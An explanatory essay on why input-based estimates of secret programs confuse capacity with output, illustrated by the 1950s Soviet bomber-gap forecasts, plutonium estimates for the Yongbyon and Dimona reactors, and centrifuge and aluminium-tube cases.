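# Estimating a secret program's output from its inputs, and why capacity is not output

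## What it means to estimate output from inputs

An input-based estimate infers how much a program produces from the resources it has, such as buildings, machines, materials, electricity, money and staff. Outsiders resort to this method when they cannot see the product. American intelligence agencies used it to estimate Soviet bomber production in the 1950s, arms-control analysts apply it to centrifuges and reactors, and researchers outside the large AI developers now apply it to data centers and spending. Its characteristic error is to assume that a program produces as much as its inputs allow.

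Estimators can mistake capacity for output because the data they can get covers a program's inputs but not what it produces. They can measure the size of a factory from photographs of its roof. CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow Airframe Plant No. 30*, for instance, relies on measurements of German photographs from the Second World War, which analysts combined with other intelligence to work out what each building was for. Estimators can also buy satellite images, customs records and company accounts that cover other inputs, but neither these nor the photographs show how many aircraft left the plant.

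### The terms

A bakery with two identical ovens illustrates four terms. The *nameplate figure* of an oven is its rated or designed performance, regardless of what it achieves in use, say 100 loaves an hour. *Capacity* is the most the bakery could produce in a period if everything worked and all of it served one goal, which is 12,000 loaves in a 60-hour week. *Output* is what the bakery actually produces in that week, in the units the estimator cares about, perhaps 2,000 loaves. *Utilisation* is the share of installed capacity that is running, averaged over time. If one oven is off all week and the other is on half the time, utilisation is 25%.

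*Efficiency* is how much the running equipment produces compared with its rated output for the same hours. Half-filled trays and burnt loaves both lower it. *Allocation* is the choice of how much capacity to devote to each product. An hour of oven time used for cakes can't be used for bread. A *bottleneck* is the stage or input that limits total output. If the only mixer makes dough for 80 loaves an hour, adding a third oven doesn't increase output.

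A power station's output can be far below its capacity even when nothing is wrong. The US Energy Information Administration's guide *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* treats capacity as a rate and generation as a quantity. A 1-megawatt generator produces 1 megawatt-hour if it runs at full power for an hour, and half that at half power. Some plants exist only to cover short peaks in demand and stand idle for long periods. Because they draw power while idle, they may use more electricity than they generate over a month. An observer who knew only such a plant's nameplate capacity would estimate a large output for a month when its net output was negative.

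### The chain of factors

The terms combine into a simple product:

output = capacity × share installed × share of time running × efficiency × share directed at the goal

Capacity here means how much a plant is designed to produce, such as 100 aircraft a year for an aircraft plant. The share installed is the fraction of the designed equipment that is in place.

| Factor | Value | Aircraft a year |
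|---|---|---|
| Rated capacity | | 100 |
| Share of equipment installed | 0.8 | 80 |
| Share of time running | 0.6 | 48 |
| Efficiency while running | 0.7 | 33.6 |
| Share directed at this aircraft | 0.5 | 16.8 |

A fifth of the tooling has not arrived, the lines are idle two days in five, the crews work at 70% of the designed pace, and half of the work goes into a different aircraft. None of these problems is a disaster on its own, but together they reduce the plant's output to about 17 aircraft.

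That product covers a single stage, and an aircraft needs several. The total cannot exceed what the slowest stage allows, so the estimator has to work out each stage separately and take the smallest result. If the engine works can supply engines for only 12 aircraft a year, the plant delivers 12, however large its assembly hall. (The shortage will also show up as idle time in the hall. An estimator who has observed the idle time should therefore not subtract the shortage again as a further factor.)

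The error is to set every factor after the first to one. In the example, this gives 100 aircraft, six times too many. Few analysts go that far. More often they discount for missing tools and idle time but leave out efficiency and allocation because they have no evidence on them, and arrive at 48. Leaving a factor out of the multiplication is the same as setting it to one, which is about the least likely value for efficiency or allocation.

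An estimate that includes every factor can still be far too high, because errors in a product multiply. Four factors that are each 30% too high multiply the result by 1.3⁴, or about 2.9. Suppose the analyst gets the installed share right but puts the plant's rating at 130 instead of 100, its running time at 0.78, its efficiency at 0.91 and the share for this aircraft at 0.65. Each figure would look plausible on its own, but the estimate comes to 48, the same as for the analyst who forgot two factors.

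Errors that fall at random, some high and some low, partly cancel. With four independent errors of about 30% each, the typical error in the result is a factor of about 1.7. But estimators' errors are often not independent. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff's history of the CIA's early work on Soviet forces, describes analysts who hedged toward the most plausible worst case. They thought this was prudent because an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean some excess insurance. Analysts who prefer to err high will tend to round every factor up, and four 30% errors in the same direction compound to a factor of about 2.9.

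### How far real plants fall short

Setting the factors to one overstates output because real plants don't run close to their limits. The Federal Reserve's *Capacity Utilization Explanatory Notes* define capacity as the greatest output a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule after normal downtime. Even though this definition already allows for downtime, US manufacturing averaged only 78.2% of capacity between 1972 and 2024. It passed 90% only in wartime, and none of the broad industrial aggregates has ever reached 100%. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) puts manufacturing at 75.9% for September 2026 and its 2009 low at 63.4%. Assuming full use would have overstated output by about 28% in an average year and 58% at that low.

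These are commercial factories, and their unused capacity depends partly on demand. A weapons program in a hurry may run closer to the wartime figures, while one short of spare parts could fall far below the 2009 low. The averages are a reason not to assume a utilization rate of 1.0, but they are not estimates of a weapons program's rate.

Factory engineers use a similar chain of factors to measure losses inside a plant. *Overall equipment effectiveness* is the ratio of what a machine actually makes to what it could ideally make. The review article *Overall Equipment Effectiveness* (2020) divides it into availability (whether the machine is running), performance (how fast it runs) and quality (how many of its products meet the requirements). Availability corresponds to the share of time running, and performance and quality together make up efficiency as defined above. The engineers' measure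 leaves out the share installed and the share directed at the goal. Managers hardly need these because they know which machines are in the building and what has been ordered. An outsider has to estimate both, which adds two sources of error.

### Bottlenecks, inefficiency and choice

An estimate based on capacity can be too high because another stage limits production, because the program runs its equipment badly, or because its leaders want something else from it. The result looks the same from outside in each case, but different evidence would reveal each cause.

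A bottleneck depends on the whole process, so studying one building in detail won't reveal it. The estimator needs a list of the stages and some idea of how much each can pass on to the next. Even insiders find this hard. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,865 time records from a Seagate factory, following 22 batches of wafers through every step of production. The batches spent only 20.2% of their time in processing. During the two months of the study, the worst bottleneck moved from the steps that deposit insulating layers to the steps that inspect the wafers, so an outsider who finds a bottleneck should expect the finding to go out of date. The researchers ranked the steps with an index built from five signals. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with each step's measured contribution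 to production time, which is a good but imperfect result, and it required a time stamp on every step. The study measured delay, which is not quite the same as lost output.

Estimating a plant's inefficiency requires evidence from inside the plant or, failing that, from plants of the same kind. Similar plants are a limited guide because productivity varies widely even within an industry. In *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of research on why businesses differ, Syverson (2010) reports that within narrowly defined American industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. For China and India, he cites ratios of more than 5 to 1. Most of this research measures output in revenue, but Syverson notes that the spread is even wider in physical quantities, the relevant measure for someone counting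 aircraft or bombs.

The spread also depends on how many of the inputs the estimator knows. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How does productivity vary by establishment?* (2024), plants at the 75th percentile of the average US manufacturing industry produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work in 2021 as plants at the 25th. For output per unit of all inputs combined, the ratio was about 1.7. So an estimator who knows only the size of the workforce faces a wider range than one who also knows the machinery and materials. Small workshops account for little of the gap in output per hour, since the ratio falls only to about 2.55 when the agency weights plants by the hours their staff work.

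Efficiency tends to persist. In the studies Syverson reviews, a plant's productivity carries over from one year to the next with a coefficient of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so one solid observation remains partly informative for a while. Without one, assuming that a secret program is "about as efficient as ours" is a guess from the middle of a wide range.

Choice is a different kind of factor. Measuring a plant will not show what its owners want from it, since two identical halls can serve different plans. The relevant evidence is orders, budgets, military doctrine, past decisions, and traces of the products themselves. Choices can also change faster than buildings, so choice is the factor most likely to spoil a forecast that was sound when analysts wrote it.

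### Upper bounds and best estimates

People keep reasoning from inputs because inputs are visible and countable, and large ones are hard to hide. Inputs also give an upper bound on output, which is sometimes all a decision requires. If the only plant can make at most 100 aircraft next year, analysts can rule out a fleet of 300 new ones without knowing anything about efficiency or intentions.

Unlike an upper bound, a best estimate is a number that output should be about as likely to exceed as to fall below. In the example, 100 is the upper bound and 17 is the best estimate. Confusion arises when planners use an upper bound as if it were a best estimate.

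A March 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, an agreed judgment of the US intelligence agencies, shows how easily that happens, even to careful people. The estimate, reprinted in CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, covers Soviet "gross capabilities" for attacking the United States through mid-1959. A footnote defines the term as the probable maximum scale of attack by the forces in question. The agencies explained that the USSR could acquire these capabilities, and that they believed it probably would, but that they could not say with confidence it would have them in 1959, because Moscow might revise its bomber goals or put its effort into missiles.

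The caveats seem reasonable, but the estimates used one set of numbers both for what the Soviet Union "could acquire", which is an upper bound, and for what it was "likely to acquire", which is a best estimate. Projections from those years put the Soviet heavy bomber force at 700 to 800, but by Garthoff's count the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 tankers.

Input-based estimates can also be too low. A calculated maximum is an upper bound only if the estimator has counted every input and assumed the highest possible output from each. Garthoff lists underestimates from the same decade, including those of the Soviet medium bomber force between 1954 and 1957 and, in the mid-1950s, of uranium supply and the production of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs.

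Unseen slack can also mislead an estimate. After the Second World War, the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry into the results of Allied bombing, found that the German war economy had more slack than anyone had realised. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey*, a partial demobilisation after the fall of France in 1940 had left it with excess capacity, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith calculated that Germany did not truly mobilise until late in the war. Anyone who had treated Germany's early wartime output as its capacity would have set the limit too low, which is the reverse of the usual mistake of treating capacity as output.

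American estimators also expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. A US assessment, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, put the earliest remotely possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. CIA analysts were still repeating the 1953 date three days before President Truman announced the test, according to the National Security Archive.

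The inputs had been a problem throughout. The same assessment conceded that earlier figures for Soviet uranium reserves were too low, and it raised the expected number of bombs accordingly. Another declassified paper at the National Security Archive reports definite proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water, which some reactors need in order to produce plutonium. The paper concluded from this that the Soviets could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied only on heavy-water reactors. The arithmetic may well have been right, but the Soviets had decided to make their plutonium in a graphite reactor, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains, so their supply of heavy water did not limit when they could have a bomb.

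## Turning factory floor space into a production rate

To estimate a factory's monthly aircraft production from its floor space, an analyst has to measure the building, apply the ratio of output to floor space from a factory with known production, guess the working hours and allow for workers getting faster with practice. Only the measurement comes from evidence about the plant itself.

### From roof to rate

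CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957) shows how much work it takes to measure floor space. The plant built the M-4, a four-engined jet bomber known in the West as the Bison. Analysts measured the plant's roofs on German air photographs from September 1942 and got 2.1 million square feet. Roof area doesn't show how many storeys a building has, so they added 280,000 square feet for upper floors, based mainly on prisoner-of-war reports and ground-level photographs. Three large new buildings, finished by early 1956, brought the total to at least 2.8 million square feet.

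Final assembly took place in a hall of 480 by 400 feet, about 7% of the total floor area, and the analysts had no information about its layout. They linked two of the new buildings to the Bison because construction began around the time of the first reports of Bison production. The study estimates floor area but gives no production rate.

To estimate a production rate, an analyst also needs a figure for output per square foot. Suppose that an American plant of 4 million square feet makes 10 similar bombers a month (these numbers are invented). At the same ratio, Fili's 2.8 million square feet would yield 7 a month. But if the American plant has 400,000 square feet of final assembly, comparing only assembly space gives Fili fewer than 5 a month. An analyst can't tell from photographs which comparison is better.

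Using the borrowed ratio also assumes that Fili works the same hours as the American plant. If the American plant runs two shifts and Fili runs one, the estimate falls from 7 bombers to about 3.5. If Fili runs three, it rises to about 10, provided that Fili can find the workers and parts.

The analyst then allows for practice. Aircraft engineers had known since the 1930s that the labour needed for each aircraft falls by a roughly fixed share every time a factory's cumulative output doubles. This is the *learning curve*:

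hours for the nth aircraft = hours for the first × n^b, where b = log₂(1 − share saved per doubling)

A common rule of thumb for airframes was that the labor hours per aircraft fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, which makes b about −0.32. If the first bomber takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the 64th about 26,000. A workforce that supplies 200,000 hours a month can then build 2 bombers a month at the start and nearly 8 a month by the 64th, with no new buildings or staff. Assuming a 10% reduction per doubling instead roughly halves the later rate, to fewer than 4 a month.

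The curve also makes counting errors worse. If an analyst believes a plant has built 40 bombers when it has built 10, the analyst will place it two doublings too far along the curve and, at 20% per doubling, overstate its current rate by a factor of about 1.6. This error is separate from the overcount of 30 bombers.

Finally, the analyst multiplies the rate by the number of months in the forecast, assuming that the plant will retain its workers and suppliers for years and that the government will keep wanting the same aircraft.

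### The heavy bomber forecasts

In 1954 US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. They thought Soviet designers would advance in an orderly way from the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, to something like the B-52, the new American jet heavy bomber.

An air display in 1955 upset this view. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets appear to have flown the same 10 Bisons past the reviewing stand in different formations, leading observers to conclude that there were at least 20. Because some aircraft in any force are out of service at a given time, analysts took 20 in the air to mean up to 40 in all. The 10 were probably the only Bisons that existed. CIA (1992), the agency's history of its U-2 spy plane, cites reports of more than 30 Bisons over the spring and summer of 1955.

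The analysts got from 20 to 40 by applying the chain of factors in reverse. They divided their count by the share of aircraft in working order, which doubled a count that was already twice the true number.

In July 1955 the Soviets also showed three examples of the Tu-95, or Bear, a turboprop heavy bomber. It too seemed to be in series production, and the forecasts rose quickly. According to the CIA's U-2 history, General Nathan Twining, the US Air Force chief of staff, testified in the Senate early in 1956 that Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s. He said the Soviets could stay ahead for a while "if they keep on the production curve we are now predicting."

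The agencies set out that curve in March 1956 in CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), whose caveats about "gross capabilities" appeared earlier. The estimate credits Soviet units with about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in January of that year, though the agencies admitted that their evidence of Bears in units was tenuous. They forecast that by mid-1959 Soviet factories would have built 700 Bisons and 460 Bears, with 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service. If the Soviet Union had built about 40 Bisons by January 1956, reaching 700 meant building roughly 16 a month for three and a half years.

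The next forecast, in CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), was 500 Bisons and 300 Bears. The Army's intelligence chief disagreed and proposed a range.

| Forecast | For | Bisons | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | mid-1959 | 400 | 300 |
| January 1957 | mid-1960 | 500 | 300 |
| Army dissent, January 1957 | mid-1960 | 180–500 | 240–300 |
| What happened | | fewer than 100 ever built | about 100 kept in service |

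The last row comes from CIA's history and covers the bomber force, excluding the additional Bear models the Soviet Union built for its navy. Garthoff's peak of 150 heavy bombers and about 50 tankers fits that row reasonably well. Even the low end of the Army's range, 420 aircraft in all, was about twice that total.

### What the forecasts rested on

The size of the Moscow plant seems to have had little influence on the bomber gap. CIA's account of the gap gives the air display as the immediate cause and describes a series of overestimates of production rates that followed, but it does not mention floor space. The Fili study is dated October 1957, after officials had begun to doubt the forecasts, although analysts may have had earlier measurements.

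The January 1957 estimate used factory capacity as a check. The agencies noted that the Soviet Union had the capacity to meet their forecast, but would have to assign a larger share of its aircraft factories to heavy bombers. Because capacity is only an upper bound on output, this check confirmed that the forecast was possible but did little to show that it was likely.

Their positive evidence was thin. The CIA lists the growth of the long-range force from 48 regiments to 61 during 1956, the replacement of old Tu-4s, the introduction of the Bison and Bear, and signs that the Soviets were developing in-flight refuelling. The aircraft counts in the two estimates show that the growth was in medium bombers. Between January and October 1956 the long-range force grew by 260 aircraft, because the number of Tu-16s, a twin-engined medium bomber called the Badger, rose by 275 while the number of Tu-4s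 fell by 15. The estimated number of heavy bombers did not change.

The rest of the estimate had to come from assumptions about future production and about what Moscow needed. According to CIA's 1956 text, the agencies based their production figures on the available intelligence, Soviet ability to produce and Soviet requirements for a long-range force. They judged those requirements largely by asking what a country in the Soviet position would want for an attack on the United States.

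The Army's dissent is the best analysis in these documents. In a footnote, the Army's intelligence chief calculated that the Soviets would have to build more than 10 Bisons a month to reach 500. The evidence showed 2 or 3 a month, a rate that had been roughly constant for some time. To close the gap, the Soviets would have to assign more factories to the Bison soon and run every factory at or near its optimum rate. He therefore proposed a range, from continued production at the observed rate up to the agreed forecast.

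He also pointed out that some of the tankers needed to refuel the Bisons in flight would probably have to come from the same production lines as the bombers. The agencies thought a force of 500 Bisons would need some 350 tankers, so a sensible Soviet planner would have built fewer bombers.

The January 1957 estimate was also less candid than the one before it. In March 1956 the agencies had jointly warned that Moscow might change its bomber plans. The 1957 estimate gave a shorter warning, and only in a footnote, although the intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff wanted it in the main text.

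### What the U-2 saw

The U-2 gave analysts their first chance to see the bomber bases from above. On 4 July 1956 one flew over Leningrad and several major airfields, partly to count Bison bombers. The next day another photographed the Fili plant through heavy cloud, along with the Ramenskoye airfield, where the Soviets tested the bomber. By 10 July U-2s had made five flights over the Soviet Union.

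The CIA's history reports that the July U-2 flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. In a popular version, a U-2 photographed about 30 Bisons at a single airfield, and analysts at first multiplied that number by the number of bases and became more alarmed. The CIA's account is more reliable because its historians drew on the agency's mission folders and the photo-interpretation centre's own history.

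The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons. The photographs showed no Bisons at nine bases, which was much better evidence against a force of 100 than against one of 40. The agencies believed that Soviet long-range bombers had about 25 home bases. If 100 Bisons had been at four of them, a random choice of nine bases would have missed them all about one time in seven. If 40 Bisons had been at two bases, the chance of missing them would have been 40%. The planners were looking for Bisons rather than choosing bases at random, which makes the evidence stronger.

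They were enough for the White House to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s. In November 1956 the CIA began to issue lower figures for Bison production without naming the U-2 as the source. Some members of Congress, who did not know the U-2 existed, suspected that someone had inflated the earlier figures to get the Air Force more money or lowered the new ones to cut spending.

Estimates of Soviet bomber strength changed slowly after the U-2 photographs, although CIA's historians write that the photographs ended the controversy. In January 1957, more than four months after the photo-interpreters had finished their initial evaluation, the agencies forecast 500 Bisons. Secrecy probably contributed to the delay, because the CIA's Office of Security kept U-2 material out of the agency's publications and many analysts never saw it. This may be why the Fili study still relied on roof measurements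 from 1942 German photographs some 15 months after a U-2 had photographed the plant.

The forecast failed because fewer bombers arrived than expected. In May 1957 the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which drafted such forecasts, reviewed the count. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) puts 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in operational units, whereas a 1956 estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. The board wrote that the program had "again lagged behind our estimates" and questioned the forecast of 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960.

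Its figures came from observed deliveries, so they started with finished products, as wartime estimates from serial numbers had. The board treated them as minimums. It was also cautious about the trend because some inconclusive evidence suggested that Bison production at Fili was finally rising. It proposed to collect evidence for several more months rather than correct the estimate at once, and to start work early on that year's full review. By 1958, according to CIA's history, analysts had brought their projections close to reality.

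The count of about 40 Bisons is also suspect. It matches the number analysts derived from the air display, and it barely changed between January 1956 and May 1957, even though the Army believed the Fili factory was building 2 or 3 a month, which would have added roughly 30 to 50 aircraft. Either many of the new aircraft went somewhere other than operational units, or the original 40 was too high and real deliveries slowly caught up with it. The second explanation fits the nine empty bases better, but the documents aren't enough to confirm it.

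### Why the bombers never came

The Army's footnote can be used to divide the error in the Bison forecast roughly into two parts. The agreed forecast was 500 aircraft, but production at the observed rate until 1960 would have led to about 180. So about 320 of the overestimate came from assuming that more factories would join the program and that all of them would run near their best. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons, so at least 80 more came from assuming that production would continue at the observed rate.

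The Bison's shortcomings were one reason to stop building it. CIA's historians conclude that the Soviets apparently never regarded the aircraft as satisfactory. Range was an obvious weakness. In 1957 the American agencies calculated that one refuelling would roughly double the area of the United States that an improved Bison could reach on a return flight from the Soviet Far East. The Bear could fly further and remained the mainstay of the heavy bomber force throughout the Cold War, while many Bisons ended up as tankers.

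Soviet leaders were also less interested in heavy bombers than American analysts assumed. By the late 1950s at the latest, they had decided to concentrate on intercontinental missiles, whose numbers American analysts later overestimated in the "missile gap". Analysts could not have learned of that decision by measuring the Fili factory.

These causes overlap. If Moscow had liked the Bison and wanted 500 of them, it might well have found the extra factories. An increase of 275 Badger medium bombers in nine months is about 30 a month, so Soviet industry could produce large jet aircraft quickly. The comparison is loose because the Badger is a simpler aircraft with two engines, but it suggests that the agencies misjudged what Moscow would order more than what Soviet factories could build.

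### Floor space in the 1980s

In 1981 the US Defense Department again used floor space in a public survey of Soviet military power. It reported that the floor space of the main Soviet arms plants had grown by about a third since 1970, and presented this as a sign that the arms industry was expanding strongly. Two years later the CIA told Congress that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976.

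Both findings could be true, since a government can enlarge its factories without buying more from them. A shift to fewer but more elaborate weapons would not explain much of the difference between the findings, because the CIA measured purchases by their cost at constant prices, so a more elaborate weapon counted for more. The CIA's figure was also an estimate, and its analysts had to guess many of the prices, but they began by counting weapons.

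## Turning reactors and centrifuges into amounts of bomb material

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in a reactor's uranium fuel while the reactor runs, or highly enriched uranium, which most countries now make in centrifuges. Outsiders estimate a country's stocks of both from its equipment. Physics sets a fairly firm maximum on how much plutonium a reactor can make, but the output of centrifuges depends on how well they work, and the highest published estimate for a single Iranian model is about 30 times the lowest.

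### The plutonium rule

Arms-control analysts use a short formula for reactors that burn natural uranium:

plutonium in grams = thermal power in megawatts × days × share of time running × 0.9

Thermal power is the heat a reactor gives off, which is several times the electricity it could supply. The share of time running is the year's heat divided by the heat from a year at full power, so a reactor that runs all year at half power counts as 0.5. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, applies the formula to a 25-megawatt reactor. At 80%, which he considers about the limit for this reactor, the reactor makes 25 × 365 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 6,570 grams, or 6.6 kg of plutonium a year. At 30% it makes 2.5 kg. If a bomb takes 5 kg, the reactor makes enough for one every nine months at 80% and one every two years at 30%.

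The 0.9 factor is much more reliable than any ratio of aircraft to floor space. When a uranium atom splits, it releases a nearly fixed amount of energy and a few neutrons, some of which turn other uranium atoms into plutonium. A reactor therefore produces heat and plutonium in a nearly fixed proportion, which a third shift or a more practised workforce can't change. Albright allows the factor to vary by up to 10% for weapons-grade plutonium, whereas the invented bomber estimate for Fili nearly tripled between one shift and three.

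Other versions of the rule use rounder numbers. Milan's *Arithmetic of power and plutonium* quotes the physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak, who give about one gram of plutonium per megawatt per day and say the first reactor at Hanford, in the United States, made about 100 kg a year at 250 megawatts. At 0.9 grams, the same reactor would make 82 kg a year if it ran without stopping.

The factor also drops if the operator wants electricity more than bombs, because the fuel then stays in longer and some of the plutonium itself splits. For a planned North Korean reactor of about 700 megawatts, Albright calculated 140 to 180 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, but only 90 to 120 kg of a poorer grade if the reactor ran for power. An analyst who uses 0.9 for such a reactor overestimates its output, so the result still works as an upper bound.

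The remaining unknowns are the reactor's power and its running time. Neither can be derived from physics, and they cause most of the disagreement over real programs.

### North Korea's Yongbyon reactor

North Korea makes its plutonium in a small reactor at Yongbyon, which started up in 1986. Estimates of its thermal power range from 20 to 30 megawatts, and Albright uses 25. If the reactor had run at 80% of capacity until the spring of 1994, it would have made 53 kg of plutonium. Albright gave this as an upper limit and said few people believed the reactor had run that well. One American official said it ran poorly for the first year and a half, and another admitted that US agencies did not know its exact power in the early years.

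Albright could also work backwards from the fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear sites, had taken samples that showed how long some of the early fuel had spent in the reactor. If all the fuel was like the samples, the core held about 14 kg of plutonium in 1989, and the reactor had run about 55% of the time. An American official gave a lower figure for the average fuel, which implies that the core held about 10 kg and the reactor had run 35 to 40% of the time.

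The amount of that plutonium North Korea removed depends on a single shutdown in 1989. US Defense Secretary Les Aspin said it lasted 100 days, and an official later corrected this to about 70. That was long enough to unload roughly half the core (7 kg of plutonium) with one refuelling machine, or possibly all of it (14 kg) with two. North Korea admitted to recovering about 90 grams. When it emptied the reactor in 1994, it used a second machine that Western intelligence had not known about and removed most of the fuel in under a month. An IAEA official said this machine had arrived only weeks earlier, so its use in 1994 does not show that North Korea had two machines in 1989.

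The core removed in 1994 contained about 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 8 kg. If it was the reactor's first core, the reactor had averaged roughly 40% of full power over eight years.

Later stoppages were much longer. An agreement with the United States kept the reactor off from 1994 until early 2003. It closed again in 2007 and restarted in August 2013, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* pages. The IAEA then saw no sign of operation from December 2018 until mid-2021, according to Dominguez and Smart's *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA*. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), which relies on satellite images, dates the start of the latest run to October 2024. A European Union statement from September 2026, on the website of its diplomatic service, the EEAS, describes the reactor as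 still running.

These dates make a large difference to the estimate. Forty years at 6.6 kg a year, from 1986 to 2025, would come to about 260 kg. Leaving out the known long shutdowns reduces the period to about 22 years and the total to about 147 kg. Albright's own median, which he gave to VOA Korea (2026), is 73 kg of separated plutonium by the end of 2025. This implies that even between the long shutdowns the reactor averaged only about 40% of full power. (The true share is slightly higher, since some plutonium was still in the reactor. It is also not independent evidence, because Albright had to judge the running time to reach his 73 kg.)

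Other published figures look inconsistent mainly because they count different things. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) listed three batches that add up to 43 to 57 kg. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Yongbyon reactor and fuel cycle* (2014) put the remaining stock at 30 to 34 kg, after North Korea had used some in tests. The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives about 40 kg for 2024. Converting a stock into a number of bombs adds more uncertainty. The 2014 presentation allows 2 to 5 kg per weapon, so its estimated stock could make 6 to 17 bombs.

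In March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, whom CSIS quotes, estimated that North Korea had extracted about 100 kg of plutonium over 30 years, 16 kg of it in the previous year. Even if the reactor never stops, it can make at most 8.2 kg a year at 25 megawatts, or just under 10 kg at 30 megawatts, so it could not have made 16 kg in one year. North Korea may have extracted plutonium from several years' fuel at once. Otherwise the minister's figure is too high or includes plutonium from another source.

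### Judging running time from outside

Analysts judge whether the Yongbyon reactor is running mainly by looking for warm water. The reactor's cooling water carries away its heat and flows into the Kuryong River, where satellites can photograph the discharge. 38 North also looks for vehicles near the reactor. For the separate plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, it looks for smoke from the boiler house that supplies the steam. That smoke appeared throughout the spring of 2025 and stopped some time after June, but there were too few images to narrow down the date.

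This kind of evidence can rule out some levels of output. In 2018 the IAEA saw the steam plant working only between late April and early May. According to Arab News, the agency concluded that this was too short a time to process a complete reactor core.

Water discharge is weaker evidence of how much the reactor produces, because it shows that the cooling system is on but not how much heat it is carrying. It may not even show that a reactor contains fuel. Yongbyon has a second, newer reactor with a rated thermal power of 100 megawatts, and its discharge stopped and started several times in 2025. 38 North interpreted this pattern in November as a sign that North Korea was still testing the reactor before loading fuel. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025), the IAEA's director general told his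 board the same month that the reactor had been in stable operation until early August. Both were describing much the same discharge, but if 38 North was right, the reactor had made no plutonium.

Forecasts also depend on whether the reactors are finished. In 1994 North Korea was building two much larger ones, and Albright calculated that all three could make about 1,700 kg of plutonium by 2010, at a running share of 60%. He noted that this depended on North Korea completing the two new reactors, which it never did. By late 2025 only the main hall of the middle-sized reactor was left, and workers were apparently preparing to take that down too.

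### Israel's Dimona reactor

The power of Israel's Dimona reactor, in the Negev desert, is disputed. France helped build it around 1960, and its stated thermal power was about 24 megawatts. It uses natural uranium, so the rule applies fairly well and gives 6.3 kg of plutonium a year at 80% of that capacity.

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, told the *Sunday Times* that Israel was extracting about 40 kg of plutonium a year. To make that much at an 80% capacity factor, a reactor would need a power of about 150 megawatts. The French journalist Pierre Péan had reported earlier that the builders sized the reactor's cooling system for about three times its stated power, which suggests around 70 megawatts and 18 kg a year. Many outside estimates since then have used a figure near 70 megawatts, assuming that Israel raised the power at some point.

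| Assumed thermal power | Plutonium a year at 80% | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 megawatts | 6.3 kg | 250 kg |
| 70 megawatts | 18 kg | 740 kg |
| 150 megawatts | 39 kg | 1,580 kg |

Vanunu worked inside the plant and could see the product, but the rate he knew may have been that of a good week, or the rate the extraction plant was built for, rather than a yearly average. Israel has never published the reactor's operating record. An analyst can calculate plutonium production fairly reliably from a reactor's power, but starting with the wrong power will give a precise answer that is wrong by a factor of six.

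### From purchased parts to separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and bombs generally use uranium with about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium in gas form. The *separative work unit*, or SWU, measures the work this takes, and analysts rate a centrifuge by how many SWU it performs a year. Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, estimate that enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU. Others use about 4,000 because they assume a smaller bomb.

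An estimator may have to follow centrifuges through five stages: parts bought, machines assembled, machines installed, machines running, and separative work achieved. Something is lost at every stage, and the losses can be total. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) cites an IAEA figure that Iran bought about 2,000 components and some sub-assemblies between 1985 and 2002. Iran did not complete its first full group of 164 linked machines until March 2006.

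The best-known failure at the first stage came after Iraq tried to buy some 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes in 2001, and the CIA mistakenly concluded that they were for centrifuges. In a public paper of October 2002, the agency estimated that a few tens of thousands of centrifuges made from tubes of that size could enrich enough uranium for a couple of bombs a year. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. Most of the other agencies sided with the CIA.

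Two official inquiries found that the specialists had been right. The Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that the information available before the war already pointed to a conventional rocket program. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb agreed in 2005. It especially criticized the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who had called the tubes a poor fit for rockets although Iraq had been making rockets from similar tubes for years. The CIA's arithmetic about tens of thousands of centrifuges may have been sound, but none of the tubes were intended for centrifuges. The analysts were ready to believe the worst partly because they had missed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program before 1991.

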